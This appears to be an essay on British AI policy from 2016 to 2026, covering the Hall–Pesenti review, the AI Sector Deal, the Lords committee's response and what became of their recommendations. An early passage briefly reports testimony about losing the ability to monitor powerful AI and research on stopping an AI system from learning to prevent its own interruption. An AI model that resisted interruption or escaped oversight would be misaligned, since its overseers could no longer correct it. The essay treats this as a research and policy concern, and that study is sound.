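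Nine months before the strategy appeared, Parliament heard about a more serious kind of risk from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. On 24 May 2016 he told the Commons committee that, in surveys, the average AI expert gave a 50% chance of AI reaching human level in almost all domains by some date between 2040 and 2050, and about a 10% chance of it happening in the 2020s. He said that once people could no longer understand and monitor everything powerful systems did, they would still need the systems' actions to be "aligned with our interests".

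The committee's chair asked whether it was too early for research on how to check that such systems do what people intend. Cotton-Barratt replied that it was "mostly that not enough people are doing it". He asked MPs to make sure that the rules they wrote for current systems would still work if AI became much more powerful, but he didn't ask for a law on long-term risk and said it was too early for definitive answers. At the same hearing, Jennings thought that general AI was "an extremely long way away".

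In its report, the committee quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". It also mentioned work by Google DeepMind and Oxford academics on a way for people to interrupt an AI system without the system learning to prevent the interruption.

The strategy's chapters on data and the digital sectors covered none of this, and its chapter on security dealt with cyber attacks and children's safety online. Theresa May had written about the opportunities in healthcare and hazardous environments and the need for high-level skills in a letter on robotics and AI dated 30 November 2016 (10 Downing Street, 2016). Hancock came closest to the subject at the techUK conference in December 2017, when he said people were worried about AI "if it gets out of hand". When Ridley asked him that month about autonomous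 weapons, he said existing international humanitarian law was sufficient.

The definition of AI may partly explain the omission. Software that does a single task can fail badly, but it is hard to imagine such software escaping human control. Most experts also thought that human-level AI was decades away, so it would be unfair to blame ministers for not regulating it in 2017.

It is fairer to judge them by their own principle of building on British strengths. Cotton-Barratt had told MPs that the UK led the world in studying the long-term effects of AI, with centres at Oxford and Cambridge, and that he knew of no academic centres doing this work beyond those he had listed. Even a small share of the £17.3 million for robotics and AI would have made a big difference to such a small field.

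The government took up the subject in 2023, when Rishi Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Its researchers test advanced models before companies release them. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that this testing complemented the work of Britain's regulators, which mostly check after a release whether companies have complied with the law. But some of the thinking of 2017 survived. Narayan described AI as "a general-purpose way of analysing large volumes of data", much as Hancock had, and welcomed a shift in international debate from long-term risks to the harms people face now.

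Nine months later the prime minister, Andy Burnham, made long-term risk a priority again. On 30 November 2026, ten years to the day after May's letter, he called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In an announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British law on AI.

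## The Hall–Pesenti review and what came of it

Ministers announced the review on 26 February 2017. It would mainly cover skills, access to data and finance, and the government said it "could inform a sector deal". The review did not cover robotics, although both projects named in the £17.3 million of grants were in that field. Hall and Pesenti published their report on 15 October.

Hall is a professor of computer science at Southampton and a former president of the British Computer Society. Pesenti co-founded Vivisimo, a search company specialising in text mining, and sold it to IBM, where he led development of the Watson AI platform. In 2017 he ran BenevolentTech, the technology arm of BenevolentAI, a British company that used AI to speed up scientific discovery. DIGIT's *Review into AI* reported that when ministers announced the review, Pesenti complained of "a lot of unwarranted negative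 hype" about AI.

The UK government's *Industry-led review details plans to supercharge UK Artificial Intelligence (AI) industry* (2017) describes the review as both independent and "industry-led". The review was independent of ministers but not of the people who stood to gain from it.

In January 2018 Facebook hired Pesenti to lead its AI research lab and the group that put AI into its products, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research guru Yann LeCun shifts role at Facebook* (2018). He was therefore a Facebook vice-president when he signed the sector deal that April. This does not show that he wrote the advice to suit Facebook, because he took the job three months after the review came out, and Facebook had so much data of its own that it had less to gain from data sharing than its smaller rivals.

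Pesenti's job at BenevolentAI during the review matters more, because the company used software to search scientific papers for possible drugs, and the review proposed giving companies more freedom to search papers this way. Hall's university, like others, could benefit from more PhD places. These interests don't make the advice wrong, but neither reviewer represented the patients and publishers whose data the industry wanted.

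### Eighteen recommendations

The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists three recommendations on data, six on skills, three on research and six on the uptake of AI. None deals directly with finance for companies, although that was part of the review's remit. The closest are requests that universities use clearer terms for spin-off companies and for more help with exports.

The review's main proposal on data was for data trusts. In the review's sense, these were frameworks for agreeing how to share data, not organisations that held it. For example, a start-up might want to use a hospital's million eye scans to train software that detects disease. The hospital's managers don't know what they can safely allow, and the start-up can't spend months negotiating. With a data trust, the two would start from terms that others had already tested. They would agree what the start-up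 could use the scans for, who could see them, how to protect patients' identities and what the hospital would get in return. The next hospital could then reuse most of the agreement.

Hospitals needed help with such agreements. In July 2017 the ICO ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken data protection law when it gave DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. But a large part of the problem was that nobody had properly told the patients. A standard contract between a hospital and a company would not fix that unless someone made sure it covered patients' interests.

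Hall and Pesenti also wanted the right to read published research to include the right to mine it, which means using software to find patterns in large numbers of papers. Since 2014, British law had allowed people to do this with works they could lawfully read, but only for non-commercial research. The change would have let a drug company look for links between genes and diseases by mining every paper its scientists could already read. Hall and Pesenti made an exception for "products that substitute for the original works". That exception would matter much more for today's AI, because a chatbot's answer might replace the papers behind it in a way that a list of possible drugs does not.

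Hall and Pesenti proposed at least 200 extra PhD places in AI, with more each year. This would be an increase of about half on 2015, when just under 400 students enrolled on such courses. They also proposed an industry-funded master's programme, starting with 300 students, and fellowships to attract leading researchers from abroad.

Four of the review's 18 recommendations relied on the Alan Turing Institute, a young data science institute that belonged to five universities. Hall and Pesenti wanted it to become the national institute for AI as well, and to help award the fellowships, coordinate demand for computing capacity and work out how to explain AI decisions.

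To increase uptake, Hall and Pesenti proposed an AI Council to coordinate the industry's growth. They also asked the ICO and the Turing Institute to develop a framework for explaining decisions made with AI, which they said would improve "transparency and accountability". This was the closest they came to the ethical questions that ministers had given to others. But they listed the framework under uptake, next to export support. Explanations were partly a way to make people comfortable with AI, much as ministers had treated privacy as a condition for growth.

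### A billion pounds, more or less

Ministers took up the review quickly. The Industrial Strategy white paper of November 2017 made AI and data one of four "Grand Challenges". In the Budget that month, the Chancellor set aside just over £75 million for the review's main recommendations, including the first 450 PhD places.

The UK government published its full response to the review, the *AI Sector Deal*, in April 2018. Hancock, who had replaced Bradley as Culture Secretary that January, signed it with Clark and the two reviewers, Hall and Pesenti.

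Hancock said the AI Sector Deal committed government and industry "to the tune of a billion pounds" (*Matt Hancock speaking at the launch of the AI Sector Deal*). The actual figure was up to £945 million. Of this, up to £603 million was "newly allocated" money from government, industry and universities, and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. Ministers counted £250 million for driverless cars separately.

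The existing money was almost certainly £300 million for data science and AI research and £42 million for the Turing Institute, since these add up to exactly £342 million. The £42 million was the institute's founding grant, which the government had cited in the Digital Strategy a year earlier.

Much of the other public money was not new in April 2018 either. The deal included £93 million for robots and AI in dangerous places such as nuclear sites and deep mines. This came from the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, on which ministers had consulted in 2017, and Clark had announced the fund's first £1 billion of spending a year before the deal. In November 2017, ministers had also announced £84 million for computing education and £20 million for technology in public services. The clearest new commitment to AI was £100 million for doctoral training.

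Ministers did not say how much of the £603 million was public money and how much was private. The company contributions for which the government gave figures total roughly £270 million, if the Turing Institute's £30 million from partners is included. The largest were £69 million for the robotics programme and an estimated £60 million towards PhDs. Some companies would probably have spent the money anyway. Ministers listed Amazon's British hiring in 2017 and Google's planned London headquarters among the investments, though both companies had decided on them before the deal existed.

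Hancock argued at the launch that AI differs from ordinary investment because its benefits compound. An apple is gone once you have eaten it, and building a bridge gives you one bridge, but an AI system "learns and gets better over time". This is only loosely true, because most AI systems stop learning when their developers finish training them, and improve when the developers train a new version.

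He also exaggerated one of the measures. He named "8,000 more computer science teachers" among the things he found most exciting, but ministers had promised to retrain up to 8,000 teachers, not to add that many. Ten weeks later he became Health Secretary and left the deal to his successor, Jeremy Wright. In August 2019 he announced £250 million for an AI laboratory in the National Health Service.

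The deal adopted most of the review's recommendations. Ministers matched the target for PhDs and promised at least 1,000 government-supported places at any one time by 2025. They cut the first master's cohort from the proposed 300 students to 200 and left out the proposed right to mine research. They also added an Office for Artificial Intelligence, a joint unit of DCMS and BEIS, to carry out the deal.

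### What the Lords wanted changed

Ten days before the deal, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* (2018), concluding that Britain was well placed to be among the world leaders in AI. The committee supported much of the review but wanted several changes. The government replied in June with *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018).

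The committee's main objection to data trusts was that people whose data went into a trust would have no say in how it was run. Ministers said they would consider how to represent those people.

The peers asked ministers to reserve part of a new £2.5 billion investment fund for AI companies that wanted to expand without seeking money abroad. This would have filled the gap that Hall and Pesenti had left and partly addressed Lord Puttnam's worry about foreign buyers. Ministers refused because the fund was open to every industry and private fund managers would decide what to back. That was consistent with letting business lead, but it was an odd reason two months after a deal that favoured one industry.

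The committee and ministers disagreed most about explanations. The committee thought it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of neural networks, the technique behind most modern AI. Ministers replied that too much emphasis on transparency could deny patients useful tools, because many of the best diagnostic systems relied on neural networks.

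Ministers had the better argument on diagnosis. Doctors can check a system's readings of scans against what later happens to the patients, even if nobody can say how the system works. The committee's rule makes more sense for decisions like refusing a loan, where an applicant who gets no reasons can hardly challenge the decision. Applying the rule to everything would keep today's most capable models out of most important work.

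The peers also wanted the industry to set up a voluntary scheme for telling consumers when AI was making significant decisions about them. Ministers said they would raise this with the AI Council, and in the meantime left it to each business.

The committee did not ask for a law on AI. It discussed machines far more intelligent than people, but believed the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". It called for a global summit to agree norms for AI. The Bletchley Park summit five years later was mainly about the dangers of the most advanced systems, which the peers had thought less pressing.

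### What survives

The government reviewed its own progress in *AI Sector Deal One Year On* (2019). The document is a useful record of what officials did but a weak evaluation, because it came from the unit responsible for delivering the deal. Many of the achievements it listed were announcements, including 1,000 PhDs that new doctoral centres were to produce over the following five years. Officials withdrew the document on 23 June 2025, the day the government published a new industrial strategy.

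| Recommendation | What followed | Position in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Data trusts | Three pilots, with results in April 2019 | No national programme; ministers are planning a National Data Library |
| Right to mine published research | Left out of the deal; ministers proposed a broader right in 2022 and dropped it in 2023 | Still in dispute, as part of the argument over copyright and AI training |
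| 200 extra PhD places | 16 doctoral centres, to train 1,000 people over five years | Continued; the state research funder announced 12 more AI centres in 2023 |
| Turing Institute as national AI institute | New role and more university partners | Still open, after a crisis over its purpose and leadership |
| AI Council | Set up in 2019, a year late | Closed in 2023 |
| Framework for explaining AI decisions | ICO and Turing Institute guidance, published in 2020 | Under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 |

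The PhD places were the clearest success, perhaps because they needed only money and a research council experienced in spending it. Proposals that required people to give up control of something were less successful.

Data trusts are an example. The Open Data Institute, a non-profit organisation, ran pilots on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich, but none on medical records, where the idea was most needed. It found strong demand, though the work covered only the early stages of planning and design. By then the UK government had redefined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data", so someone other than the hospital or the start-up would look after the scans. This was a better answer to the Lords' objection, because a steward could have a duty to the patients, but it was harder to set up, since somebody has to pay the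 steward and take responsibility when things go wrong.

The dispute over the right to mine has since become much bigger. In December 2024 ministers proposed letting companies train AI on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly, and Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, later said he regretted presenting this as the preferred option. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed in June 2025, left the question open and only required ministers to report on it. Hall and Pesenti's proposal was much narrower, covering research papers but not novels or songs. Ministers could probably have passed it in 2018 with much less opposition, but it would not have settled the present dispute.

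The Turing Institute got its national role, but the deal gave it little new money. In December 2024 more than 90 of its staff wrote to the board that they had lost confidence in the leadership. In July 2025 Kyle told the institute to concentrate on defence and national security and suggested that its funding could depend on doing so. Staff then complained to the charities regulator, and the chief executive, Jean Innes, announced her resignation in September. The 2017 recommendations may have contributed to these problems, because an institute that has to serve many universities, advise on ethics, attract researchers and help industry will find it hard to do any one of these things very well. But the institute's managers had eight years to choose priorities, so Hall and Pesenti deserve only a small part of the blame.

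Ministers had planned for the AI Council to meet by mid-2018, but a year later they were still preparing for its first meeting. Its members came from universities and from companies such as DeepMind, Microsoft and Ocado. They pressed for a national AI strategy, which the government published in 2021. Ministers closed the council in 2023, as they turned to the safety of advanced AI. The Office for AI moved into the new science and technology department that year and became part of its AI policy team in 2024. Losing the office mattered less than losing the council, because the government still had officials doing the office's work, and many more than before.

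In January 2025 the government published another plan by an outside adviser from the technology business, the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Its author, Matt Clifford, had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First with Alice Bentinck, a former member of the AI Council. He made 50 recommendations, and ministers said they would take them all forward. Like Hall and Pesenti, he wanted more public data for AI developers, more trained people, wider use of AI and clearer rules on text and data mining. The biggest difference was over computing power. Hall and Pesenti had asked research bodies to coordinate their demand for it, while Clifford wanted the state to increase its own AI computing capacity at least twentyfold by 2030 and create special zones where companies could build data centres more quickly. He also called for a new government unit to help create British AI companies that could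 compete with the world's best, whereas Hancock had been content for foreigners to own such companies as long as the work stayed in Britain.
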